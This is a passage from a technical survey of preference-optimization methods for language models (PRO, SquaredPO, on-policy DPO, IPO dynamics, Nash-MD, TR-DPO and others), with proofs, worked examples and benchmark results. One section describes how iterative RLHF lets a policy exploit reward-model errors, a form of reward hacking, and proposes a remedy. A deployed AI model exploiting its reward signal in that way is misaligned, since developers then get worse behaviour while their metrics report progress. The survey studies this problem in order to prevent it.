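PEPO also has practical drawbacks. Exact sampling draws a whole response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so it takes many attempts when the members disagree. The team mostly used a faster approximation that combines the members token by token. Either way, PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, which makes it awkward to use before a reinforcement learning stage.

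### Restoring the missing part of the regularizer

Guo and colleagues examine the label-free part of the loss, D(z), which can be computed on any pair of responses, including pairs that were never recorded. If it were computed on every pair of possible responses, it would be zero only when the policy equalled the reference. Ordinary DPO computes it only on the recorded pairs, and Guo and colleagues identify this as the reason both responses in a pair can lose probability together.

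Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) makes the full comparison practical to compute by treating all unrecorded responses as one "hyper response", H. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the recorded responses, so computing it requires no extra sampling. A coefficient α sets the strength of the regularizer. One version of PRO is equivalent to DPO with added comparisons in which H ties with every recorded response.

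Consider a unanimous pair, A over B, with one score per response. Let comparisons draw A and B 45% of the time each and H 10% of the time. If u is the implicit reward of A minus that of H, symmetry gives B a reward lower than H's by the same amount. Setting the gradient to zero leads to

0.9 σ(−2u) = 0.1 (2σ(u) − 1),

so u ≈ 1.3, and the scaled margin between A and B settles at about 2.7. A few artificial ties are enough to give the unanimous pair a finite optimum.

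Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum exists whenever α exceeds a threshold. At that optimum, responses with above-average scores have larger probability ratios than H, and those with below-average scores have smaller ones. With one pair per prompt, the chosen response has the largest ratio. Since the reference-weighted average of the ratios is 1, the chosen response must be more likely than under the reference. With several pairs per prompt, only the response with the largest ratio is guaranteed to become more likely.

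These results assume that the policy can represent any distribution, and they do not describe how a network changes during training. PRO also controls only the total probability of the responses in H, so a bad response could still gain probability while other unrecorded responses lose it. Even this control is weak for long responses, because H holds nearly all the probability under both the policy and the reference model, which keeps its log-ratio close to zero. PRO then mainly ties each recorded response to its own reference probability.

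In the experiments, DPO made a Pythia model's responses much longer as its win rate fell, while PRO kept both fairly steady. On Mistral 7B, with the best β for each method, PRO scored 6.06 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 5.52. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO scored 19.2.

In a further test, Guo and colleagues labeled each response individually as desired or undesired, then discarded 99% of the desired ones. PRO's win rate was only 5.6%, and many outputs were meaningless repetitions. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but raising α, the regularizer's strength, from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%. This is direct evidence that β and the strength of the regularizer are different controls, though it comes from one model and an extreme dataset.

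### Non-convex divergences

KL and chi-squared penalties are both f-divergences, which average some function f(ρ) over the reference's responses. The corresponding DPO loss replaces log ρ with the derivative f′(ρ). *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves that f does not have to be convex, which earlier work had required. For functions whose derivative has a limit at zero, the derivation of the loss works exactly when f′(ρ) tends to minus infinity as ρ approaches zero.

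The paper then proposes a test for displacement, based on the objective that penalizes only recorded responses. Suppose some unrecorded response has at least as high a reward as the recorded ones. If f is minimized at a ratio c ≤ 1, the optimum gives each recorded response at most c times its reference probability. For the KL function, ρ log ρ, c is 1/e, so every recorded response loses at least 63% of its reference probability. The paper calls a function displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above.

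The result of this test depends on how one writes f. Replacing ρ log ρ with ρ log ρ − ρ + 1 does not change the KL divergence, because the ratios average to 1 over the reference. The replacement also subtracts a constant from f′, but the constant cancels between the two responses, so the DPO loss stays the same. The new function, however, has its minimum at ρ = 1 and passes the test. The same loss therefore counts as both resistant and not resistant, and the criterion cannot explain why one loss causes more displacement than another. The paper presents the condition as necessary and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

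Its new loss, SquaredPO, does behave differently from DPO. It uses f(ρ) = ½(log ρ)², which gives the link (log ρ)/ρ. The link peaks at ρ = e, and beyond that the loss pushes a chosen response's probability back down. The link falls steeply as ρ approaches zero. With β = 0.01, a hundredfold drop in the rejected response's probability adds 4.6 to the scaled margin, compared with 0.046 under DPO, so the sigmoid weight shrinks after the policy has moved much less. A unanimous pair still has no finite minimum, but raising z from 5 to 10 by lowering only the rejected response's probability takes just a further 1.8-fold drop.

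On forum-post summaries, the win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against its starting checkpoint were:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline but barely improved on the starting model, so these runs show stability more than successful learning. It did reduce displacement. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. All three methods used β = 0.01, a standard choice for DPO, and tuning β separately for each method might change the ranking.

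### Matching remedies to faults

The table lists what theorems or direct calculations establish about each loss. An entry of "no" means that no such guarantee exists, even if the method helped in experiments.

| Remedy | Prevents unbounded margins | Prevents displacement | Handles poor coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Yes | No | No |
| Reward distillation | Yes, if the reward model's scores are finite | No | No |
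| χPO | Yes, if the loss clips the margin | No | Yes, if the reference wrote the responses and implicit rewards are bounded |
| Supervised term | Only if it also covers rejected responses | Limits the average fall | Only for a convex class of rewards |
| PEPO | Yes, by limiting the policy class | No | Yes, for a finite table of responses |
| PRO | Yes, if α is large enough | Yes, at the optimum with one pair per prompt | No |
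| SquaredPO | No | No | No |

No remedy has been proven to fix all three faults in a large network. The remedies can be combined, but a proof for one loss may not hold once another term is added.

To find out which fault matters most, researchers would need to compare the methods at equal KL divergence from the reference. They could train each method over a wide range of β, save frequent checkpoints and plot human-judged quality against KL divergence, with early-stopped DPO as the baseline. A remedy whose curve coincides with DPO's only slows the policy's movement away from the reference, while a higher curve means that the remedy has changed which responses gain probability.

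Two changes to the data would then help identify the cause. The first, suggested earlier, is to collect many labels for each pair. If unbounded margins cause the decline, DPO should then catch up with IPO. The second is to run everything twice, once with responses from the reference and once with responses from other models. If coverage is the main problem, χPO and PEPO should beat DPO on the reference's responses, and χPO should lose more of its advantage than PEPO on the other models' responses. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO's lead narrowed in a small synthetic problem when the data came from the reference, but nobody has yet run the full comparison on a language model. If PRO and the supervised term improve quality at equal KL divergence on both kinds of data, while extra labels make little difference, displacement would be the likelier cause.

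## Whether training on the model's own responses stabilizes it

Offline DPO can push a policy towards responses that no rater has judged. On-policy training addresses this because the current policy generates the new pairs, so raters judge the responses it has begun to favour. In one 2026 analysis, on-policy DPO converges quickly to its target, while in another from the same year, repeated updates can oscillate or collapse. Both sets of theorems can hold because they rest on different assumptions about the preferences, the reference model and the amount of data.

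### How a better policy collects better data

Suppose the starting model almost always gives response A and gives response B once in 22,000 samples. Raters prefer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum gives each response half the time. Only about one pair in 11,000 from the starting model contains both responses, so 200,000 pairs yield about 18 useful comparisons. The reward difference estimated from these has a standard error of about 0.53. Dividing by β turns an error of that size into an error of about 5.3 in the policy's log-odds, which would move B's share from 50% to about 0.5% or 99.5%, depending on the direction of the error.

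Either share makes data collection much more efficient. About one pair in a hundred now contains both responses, so a second batch of the same size yields about 2,000 useful comparisons and reduces the error to 0.05. Reaching that accuracy using only the starting model would take about 22 million pairs.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) formalize and prove this idea in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a log-linear policy class that contains the target. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of n response pairs, and the next policy exactly minimizes the DPO loss on that batch. The reference stays fixed at the starting model.

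Their coverage measure compares how much the response features vary under two policies. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy whose parameters lie within distance r of the target's. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is never more than e^(2r). If the current policy lies within distance rₖ, then with high probability the next one lies within rₖ₊₁, where

rₖ₊₁² = (c/n) C(rₖ)

and c collects the constants, the dimension and some logarithms. A smaller region guarantees better coverage, which shrinks the next region further.

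For example, if C(r) = e^(2r), n = 100c and the starting distance is 3, and we ignore the theorem's side conditions, the distance falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. If all five batches came from the starting policy, the same formula would give 0.90, and reaching 0.11 would take about 315 batches. The batches must be large enough for this to work. With n = 40c, the first round gives a distance of 3.2, so the region does not shrink.

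Kim and colleagues prove that every offline method restricted to pairs from the starting policy has a worst-case error of at least order √(C/n), where C is the coverage at the starting distance R. In their hard cases, as in the example with A and B, the starting policy rarely samples responses that the target often gives.

To reach an error of ε, offline training therefore needs on the order of C/ε² pairs. On-policy training needs roughly the larger of C log(R/ε) and R²/ε². The logarithm applies only to the cost of poor coverage, and the second term still grows like 1/ε². With R = 10 and C = 22,000, and ignoring constants, the comparison is:

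| Target error ε | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

At smaller errors, both requirements grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays near C/R², or 220. The saving in total data is large but not exponential.

The theorem's constants are too large to guide the choice of a batch size. Even when rewards are bounded so that βR = 1, the bound includes a numerical factor of about 2,800 and another factor at least as large as the square of the number of features. The result may be more useful for deciding how batch size should change during training. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about coverage, the best schedule uses large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, smaller ones in the middle, and a large one at the end for precision.

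### A sampler that needs only two rounds

Kim and colleagues also remove the dependence on the starting model's coverage. Their hybrid sampler draws half the pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen before training. That distribution is an optimal experimental design, which spreads the comparisons so that no response's reward remains much more uncertain than any other's. In the example with A and B, it would draw each response half the time.

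The fixed half makes the first policy accurate enough to cover the target. In the second round, samples from that policy improve accuracy on the responses the target is likely to produce. Two rounds are enough, with a batch size of order dR²/ε² for d features, ignoring logarithms. Like the mixed samplers of Shi, Zhou and Du, this sampler shows how much a good choice of pairs could achieve. Computing the design requires a list of all possible responses to every prompt, which nobody has for a language model.

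### Experiments with on-policy DPO

The same team trained a Pythia model of about a billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs. Over five rounds, on-policy DPO quickly improved reward and win rate. An offline run trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs levelled off early and then declined.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with labels from another reward model. The starting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0%. Preference distillation, the second method in the table, replaces yes-or-no labels with preference probabilities computed from the reward scores.

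| Method | Offline, 3 epochs | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |

These gains fit the theory but don't show that its mechanism caused them. The on-policy runs received new pairs in every round, while the offline runs repeated theirs, so the gains may come partly from having more labels, not just from labeling the current model's responses. The labels also came from a single reward model, whose scores always rank responses consistently, so cyclic preferences could not arise.

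### How sampling can change the target

If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can represent the optimum, the sampler affects only the quality of the data. For other preferences, the optimal policy also depends on the sampler. Chen and colleagues prove that with one score per response and unlimited labels, the DPO solution is the same for every sampler that covers all the responses if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they don't, more data from the same sampler cannot remove its influence.

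IPO depends on the sampler even under Bradley–Terry preferences, because it scores a response by its average win rate against sampled opponents. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 5, 4 and 0, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1. A beats C 99.3% of the time, and B beats C 98.2% of the time. IPO makes A only 1.12 times as likely as B if nearly all the opponents are C, but about 10 times as likely if they are A and B in equal shares. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that sampling more of the top responses widens the gaps between them.

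Better sampling can also correct a ranking. Suppose that response C beats each of A and B 55% of the time, while A beats B 99% of the time. Under uniform sampling, A's average win rate is 65% and C's is 53%, so IPO ranks A first even though C beats both A and B. If C makes up 90% of the samples and A and B 5% each, C ranks first, with 50.5% to A's 48%. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable sampler always exists when one response beats all the others, but no fixed sampler works for every set of preferences.

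### When repeated updates oscillate

Chen and colleagues then let each policy influence the next round. Three quantities control the process:

- α is how far the reference follows the policy. At α = 0 it stays at the original reference π₀, and at α = 1 it is the previous policy.
- λ is the on-policy share of the data. Each response comes from the current policy with probability λ and from a fixed source otherwise.
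- κ = 1/β is the strength of each update.

Let wₜ(y) be the winning rate of response y against the sampling mixture in round t. The exact IPO solution is then

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α) e^(κwₜ(y)).

Take the earlier rock-paper-scissors cycle of three responses, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a. With a uniform reference and a uniform fixed source, the uniform policy is a rest point of this update. To test its stability, write π = ⅓ + δ, where the three components of δ are small and sum to zero. The policy's log-probabilities then differ from the uniform ones by about 3δ, and the winning rates by λAδ, where

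Aδ = a(δ₂ − δ₃, δ₃ − δ₁, δ₁ − δ₂).

Near the uniform policy, a change in log-probabilities produces a third as large a change in probabilities. The next deviation is therefore

δ′ = αδ + (κλ/3)Aδ.

Multiplying out shows that Aδ is perpendicular to δ and √3·a times as long. By Pythagoras' theorem, each round multiplies the squared distance from the rest point by

α² + a²κ²λ²/3.

If this factor is above 1, the policy spirals away from the rest point and keeps oscillating. With a = 0.3, α = 0.45 and κλ = 1, the factor is 0.23, so the distance roughly halves each round. With κλ = 8, the factor is 2.12, and the distance grows by 46% per round. The deviation also turns by about 72 degrees each round, so near the rest point the policy returns to favouring the same response about every five rounds.

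If the previous policy is always the reference, α = 1 and the factor exceeds 1 whenever any of the data are on-policy. With a fixed reference, fully on-policy data and β = 0.1, IPO oscillates if each response beats the next more than about 67% of the time.

DPO is more sensitive because it fits the log-odds of preferences, which change four times as fast as the winning rates near an even split. The factor becomes α² + 16a²κ²λ²/3, so in the same setting a cycle in which each response is preferred to the next 55% of the time is enough.

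Chen and colleagues also prove that repeated IPO converges to a unique policy from any starting point if

α + (κλ/2) ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

P is the matrix of preference probabilities, and the norm is the largest factor by which P − ½ can stretch a vector. For the three-way cycle, the norm is √3·a, so the example with α = 0.45 is guaranteed to converge for κλ below 2.1. It becomes unstable above 5.2, and the theorem does not cover values in between.

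The condition becomes very strict when there are many responses. If only the number of responses is known, the theorem guarantees convergence for 1,000 responses only when β is at least 250 times the on-policy share. The corresponding DPO theorem is stricter still, requiring β to be at least 128 for four responses with a uniform fixed source, a fixed reference and an equal mix of on-policy and fixed data. Neither theorem covers the β values typical in language-model training, which are between 0.01 and 0.1.

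### When repeated updates collapse

When preferences are consistent, the problem is instead that the policy concentrates on one response. Chen and colleagues study responses with a clear ranking, where a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent and better against at least one. If the previous policy always becomes the reference (α = 1), the policy converges to giving only the top response. If α is below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the top response's share approaches 1 as κ/(1 − α) grows.

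In each round, the new log-odds between two neighbouring responses in the ranking are α times the old log-odds, plus (1 − α) times the reference's, plus κ times the difference in the responses' winning rates. If that difference stays at g, the log-odds settle at the reference's value plus κg/(1 − α).

The published proof for IPO multiplies the last term by an extra λ, which suggests that on-policy data cause the collapse. The extra λ does not follow from the update, where λ already enters through the sampling mixture, and the corresponding DPO theorem doesn't have it. Without the extra λ, the collapse at α = 1 occurs even when λ = 0 and none of the data are on-policy. The collapse happens because the reference moves, so each round can add the same preference again.

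For exact DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, the final policy is the KL-penalized optimum for a penalty of β(1 − α) instead of β. Suppose β = 1, two responses have rewards that differ by 1, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The better response then ends up with 73% of their combined probability at α = 0, 88% at α = 0.5 and 99.995% at α = 0.9.

Kim and colleagues warn against using the previous policy as the reference for the same reason. They tested REBEL, which fits differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version, which subtracts the reward the policy has already absorbed, reached 44.1% in the fifth round. With 805 test prompts, differences of about a point could be noise, so this experiment supports the warning only weakly.

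### Tests on HelpSteer preferences

To test their predictions, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters score responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores on that quality into a preference probability. Because different pairs could use different qualities, the preferences for one prompt could form a cycle.

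This produced 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 with strongly transitive preferences, and the team excluded the rest. They ran the update formula for 3,000 rounds on each case. For IPO, average oscillation in the cyclic cases grew with α and κλ, although it varied widely between cases. For DPO, it grew with κ and λ but depended little on α. In the transitive cases, larger values of κ and α concentrated the policy on fewer responses. When the team varied λ separately, a larger on-policy share made the policy slightly less concentrated, which fits the corrected reading of the collapse theorem.

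These simulations used tables of four responses and no language model. They show that the formula oscillates for more than one artificial matrix, but they do not measure how often real preferences are cyclic. Only 1.6% of the prompts produced a cycle, even though picking the qualities at random makes cycles more likely. However, four responses per prompt offer few chances for a cycle.

### Where the two analyses part

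For exact DPO with unlimited labels and one score per response, the outcome depends on the preferences and the reference:

| Preferences | Original reference throughout | Previous policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | One round reaches the KL-penalized optimum, whatever the sampler. | The policy collapses onto the best response, even without on-policy data. |
| Three-way cycle | The policy converges or oscillates, depending on β and the on-policy share. | The policy oscillates at every β if any data are on-policy. |

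Kim and colleagues work in the top-left cell, and they need several rounds only because each batch is finite. Chen and colleagues remove the sampling noise and study the effect of feedback in all four cells. Training on the model's own responses can therefore improve coverage and may still oscillate when preferences are cyclic.

Both analyses also assume that training finds the exact minimizer in each round. This assumption is harmless under Bradley–Terry preferences because the target does not change. When preferences form a cycle, the oscillation comes from the length of the full step. If training in the unstable example stopped early and moved the log-probabilities only 40% of the way to the exact solution, the factor of 2.12 would fall to 0.92 and the policy would converge.

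Stopping 40% of the way has the same effect as raising α from 0.45 to 0.78 and lowering κλ from 8 to 3.2. Chen and colleagues' advice to use a smaller α for stability applies when κ is fixed. A reference that follows the policy closely can be stable if the updates are weak enough.

### Methods designed for cyclic preferences

Game-based methods treat preference learning as a contest between two policies instead of assuming a single reward. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

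Rémi Munos and others proposed Nash-MD in 2023. In each round, the method blends the current policy with a fixed reference, then shifts the blend toward responses that more often beat its own. If the step size shrinks suitably, the policy converges to the equilibrium of a KL-penalized game at a rate of about 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. The guarantee covers the latest policy, whereas many older results on games cover only the average policy over all rounds.

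In the notation above, Nash-MD combines a small κ with an α just below 1. If κ = 1 and the ratio κ/(1 − α) is the same as in the unstable example, then α = 0.93. Because the opponent is also the blend, the squared distance is multiplied by α²(1 + a²κ²/3), or 0.89, and the policy converges.

Magnetic Preference Optimization, which Mingzhi Wang and others introduced in 2024, is designed to reach the equilibrium without a lasting KL penalty. It keeps a reference fixed while the policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalized game, then replaces the reference with that policy and repeats. For the cycle with a = 0.3 and κ = 8, each replacement multiplies the distance from the uniform policy by 1/√(1 + a²κ²/3), or 0.59. This depends on letting the policy settle first, because replacing the reference after every exact update would make the distance grow.

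These results assume that the preference probabilities are accurate and that the policies can represent the required updates. Convergence also doesn't preserve variety when preferences are consistent. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium of the unpenalized game is to always give that response, so Magnetic Preference Optimization converges to the policy that Chen and colleagues describe as a collapse.

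### What the theory of retraining adds

The classical theorems of performative prediction guarantee convergence when a model only weakly influences its own future data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that convergence can also occur under strong influence if part of the outcome does not depend on the model.

In the simplest version, the outcome is s + bf, where s is the stable signal, f is the model's prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with a squared-error loss and a penalty δ on large predictions gives

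fₜ₊₁ = (s + bfₜ) / (1 + δ).

For positive b, the predictions converge whenever b is less than 1 + δ. With b = 2 and no penalty, they grow without limit. With the same b and δ = 3, the error halves in each round and the predictions settle at s/2, which has the correct ranking but the wrong scale.

When predictions influence one another, a matrix B replaces b. Retraining then converges from every starting point if and only if every eigenvalue of the update matrix is below 1 in absolute value. The linearized update for the preference cycle has the same form, with eigenvalues α ± i·aκλ/√3. A perfectly balanced cycle contains no stable signal about which response is best, so only the original reference pulls the policy back, with a weight of 1 − α.

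Hardt also shows that a model can change which inputs it encounters without affecting the solution, if the outcome for each input stays the same and the model can fit it. Exact DPO has this property under Bradley–Terry preferences.

Language models can also be trained to imitate a mixture of real text and their own output. If 10% of the data in every round are real, the distance from the real distribution falls by 10% per round, and reducing it a hundredfold takes 44 rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data in a growing pool, and 10% of each addition is real, the distance falls only roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds.

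These rates do not apply to preference training, because raters' judgments add outside information even if the policy wrote every response. But they do suggest that reusing old on-policy pairs could slow adaptation.

### When the reward model is retrained too

Iterative reward-based training adds another feedback loop, because developers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that the usual policy update omits part of the true gradient because it treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's current responses will affect later rewards. The policy can then exploit errors in the reward model and fill the next training set with responses that do so. The paper calls the resulting decline alignment collapse.

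If the reward model is flexible enough, accurate labels on the exploited responses should correct it. In tests with small neural networks, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too limited to represent the true quality. A larger reward model often helped.

One proposed remedy adds an estimate of the missing term to each response's score. For a reward model trained with squared error, the estimate has the opposite sign to the error in the score, so it lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. Since the error is unknown in practice, a second version infers it from how the score changed when the reward model was last retrained. A drop in the score suggests that the response was overrated.

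The team tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct over 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy generated eight responses and trained on the one with the highest adjusted score. A frozen language model supplied the preference labels for the reward model. On 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the version with access to this labeller while choosing responses won 63.2% of its decided comparisons with standard training. The version without that access won 54.6% (one-sided p = 0.029).

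The 54.6% result is more relevant to practice, where nobody has an oracle for every choice. The test treats the questions as the only source of randomness, so it does not account for differences between training runs. Kim and colleagues kept the reward model fixed in their on-policy DPO experiments, which avoids the second feedback loop but lets any errors in the reward model persist.

### Data that would settle the matter

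Nobody knows how often a policy's own responses form strong preference cycles. To find out, researchers could sample several responses per prompt at different stages of training and have many raters compare every pair. They would need many raters because even weak cycles matter for DPO at small β, and distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes nearly 400 labels per pair.

Training runs could then test whether those cycles affect a real model. One group of runs would use the raters' labels, and another would use labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same raters. Both groups would vary β, the on-policy share and the amount of training per round, while keeping the original reference model. If preference cycles cause instability, only the first group should oscillate, and less training per round should reduce the oscillation. The runs would need at least 10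 to 20 rounds, because one turn of the cycle in the worked example takes about five rounds, as many as the longest runs of Kim and colleagues.

Testing the coverage argument requires an offline control that gets as many new labels as the on-policy run, all on fresh pairs sampled from the starting model. If better coverage explains the on-policy advantage, the on-policy run should still do better than this control, and the difference should be largest when the starting model rarely produces the responses that the target favours.

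## Whether the reference or the penalty should change during training

When each round's policy becomes the next reference, exact DPO can collapse onto a single response. Developers can make gentler changes by letting the reference drift slowly towards the policy, or by adjusting the penalty strength β during training. Either way, two quantities change together. When the reference drifts, it determines where the policy would settle, and the policy determines where the reference moves next. The classical convergence theorem for such coupled systems requires one quantity to move much more slowly than the other.

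### The two-timescale theorem

Let x be the fast quantity and y the slow one. Each step updates both from noisy estimates of their average directions, h and g:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + aₖ (h(xₖ, yₖ) + noise),

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + bₖ (g(xₖ, yₖ) + noise).

Borkar proved in 1997 that both converge if the step sizes meet the usual requirements for a single sequence and four further conditions hold. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, state them in a modern form:

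1. The ratio bₖ/aₖ tends to zero, as it does for aₖ = k^(−0.6) and bₖ = 1/k.
2. For every frozen value of y, the equation dx/dt = h(x, y) has a unique rest point x*(y). It attracts solutions from every starting point, and it changes smoothly with y.
3. With x always at that rest point, the slow equation dy/dt = g(x*(y), y) also has a unique rest point that attracts every solution.
4. The iterates stay bounded.

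The distance between x and x*(y) then tends to zero, and y converges to the rest point of the slow equation. In effect, the method runs the inner and outer loops together instead of finishing the inner loop before each outer step.

Borkar assumed independent noise and boundedness. Mahadevan and colleagues prove boundedness and allow Markovian noise, in which each sample can depend on the one before. Allowing Markovian noise helps when examples are drawn without replacement, because the sequence of batches is a Markov chain if its state records which examples remain in the epoch.

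The proof shows that the fast quantity never greatly exceeds the largest value the slow quantity has reached so far. It then rescales the iterates by a large number and requires the rescaled equations to pull back towards zero. The DPO loss fails this requirement even when raters disagree, because its pull on a margin is bounded and vanishes after rescaling. The pull of IPO's squared loss grows with distance, so IPO can meet the requirement.

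### A reference that follows the policy

For one pair, let u be the policy's log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, v the reference's log-odds and v₀ those of the original reference. With the reference frozen, training settles at u = v + c, where c is the optimal margin. If the pair has a single label, c is 5 for IPO with β = 0.1 and infinite for DPO, so the second condition fails for DPO even with a frozen reference.

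Suppose the reference slowly follows the policy. Its equation is

dv/dt = u − v = c.

The reference then moves at constant speed forever, and the policy stays 5 ahead of it. The slow equation has no rest point, and making the reference slower only delays the drift.

Now suppose the reference instead moves towards a mixture, αu + (1 − α)v₀. Its equation becomes

dv/dt = αc − (1 − α)(v − v₀),

which has a rest point at v = v₀ + αc/(1 − α). The policy settles at u = v₀ + c/(1 − α). For c = 5 and α = 0.9, the reference ends at v₀ + 45 and the policy at v₀ + 50. As with the repeated exact updates discussed earlier, this matches a fixed reference with a penalty of β(1 − α), here 0.01, so in this model moving the reference achieves nothing that a smaller β could not.

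The two schemes may hardly differ in a real run. If the reference covers 1% of the distance to its target at every step, after 480 steps it has moved by about 24 without the pull towards v₀ and by about 17 with it. With the pull, the reference needs about 1,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to its rest point.

### Trust-region DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to update the reference during training, together called TR-DPO (for "trust region"). After every step, the soft update replaces the reference's parameters with a weighted average of the policy's parameters (weight w) and the reference's previous ones (weight 1 − w). The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Neither version pulls the reference back towards the original, so both correspond to the drifting case.

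The loss flattens as margins grow, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard for a policy to recover once it has started losing probability on the chosen responses. They therefore update the reference, which brings the margins back to zero and restores the curvature. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis and do not prove convergence.

Resetting the margins also restores the gradient that widens them. In the one-pair model with β = 0.1 and unanimous labels, the margin reaches 29 at t = 1,000 and only 53 at t = 10,000. If a hard update resets it every 1,000 units of time, each phase adds another 29, so the total grows linearly instead of logarithmically and reaches about 290 at t = 10,000.

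The soft update keeps the reference less than one step behind the policy at the weights used in the experiments. If the policy's log-odds move by s per step, the reference trails by (1 − w)s/w, which is 0.67s for w = 0.6 and 0.25s for w = 0.8. All the scaled margins therefore stay close to zero, so every pair keeps a sigmoid weight of about 0.5 and β does little more than scale the step size. IPO's finite target also stops working, because the margin never gets near it.

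Despite this, the benchmark gains were large. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, with w = 0.8 and τ = 32. The standard error is about 0.8 points.

| Starting model | Loss | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after SFT | DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base model after SFT | IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
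| Instruct model | DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct model | IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |

The team copied the setup of the study that introduced SimPO and took the fixed-reference scores from that study, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap. On Pythia models, across three sizes, two datasets and both kinds of update, GPT-4 preferred TR-DPO to DPO in eight of twelve comparisons. It preferred DPO in the other four, three of which involved the soft update.

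Another experiment bears on whether a smaller β would do as well as a moving reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models with a range of β values, measured each policy's KL divergence from the original SFT model, and had GPT-4 grade responses to 150 provocative prompts. At low KL divergence, fixed and moving references gave similar quality. At high KL divergence, the moving reference did better, and its best score was also higher. Since the exact solutions would be equivalent, the advantage must come from the path training takes, through shared parameters or limited training time. In Rafailov and colleagues' toy sequence problem, TR-DPO also reduced the leakage of probability onto sequences outside the data. The evidence is suggestive but limited, since the quality comparison used only 150 prompts and one judge.

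### Two modules that chase each other

*Online DPO* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "fast" and "slow" differently. It keeps the reference fixed and trains two LoRA modules, updating the fast one more often than the slow one. The fast module minimizes its DPO loss plus γ times a chasing term, which is the fast module's DPO loss with the slow module as the reference. The slow module minimizes its own DPO loss minus γ times the same term. At regular intervals, the method compares the two modules' DPO losses and swaps their roles if the slow module's loss is lower.

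The ratio of update frequencies does not tend to zero, and the roles can swap, so the two-timescale theorem does not apply. The chasing term also moves the target. For a pair on which 90% of raters agree, both average updates are zero only if the modules have equal scaled margins z with

σ(z) = 0.9 + 0.4γ.

For γ = 0.1, the margin settles at 2.75 instead of the correct 2.2. For γ of 0.25 or more, the equation has no solution, so the margin never settles at a finite value, even though the raters disagree. Qi and colleagues present the persistent gradient as an advantage because ordinary DPO updates fade.

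Their main theorem gives a lower bound on regret, the average excess loss over the best fixed parameters, assuming bounded gradients and parameters. The bound is smaller when the second module is present, which allows lower regret but does not guarantee it. They report better results than DPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, but these experiments do not test convergence.

### Fixed, moving and averaged anchors

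*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) compares kinds of reference more directly. Its method, anchored DPO, divides the policy's probabilities by those of a reference, called the anchor, and rescales the results into a distribution over the candidate responses. It then fits that distribution to a target, which can express uncertainty or rank more than two responses.

Gradient descent converges linearly when the anchor is fixed, each response has its own score, and every anchored probability stays between ε and 1 − ε. Wang's stated limit on the step size is twice as large as it should be, but halving it repairs the result. Wang gives the maximum curvature as 1/4, but it is 1/2 for two equally likely responses. In that case, the largest step the theorem allows reverses the error without shrinking it.

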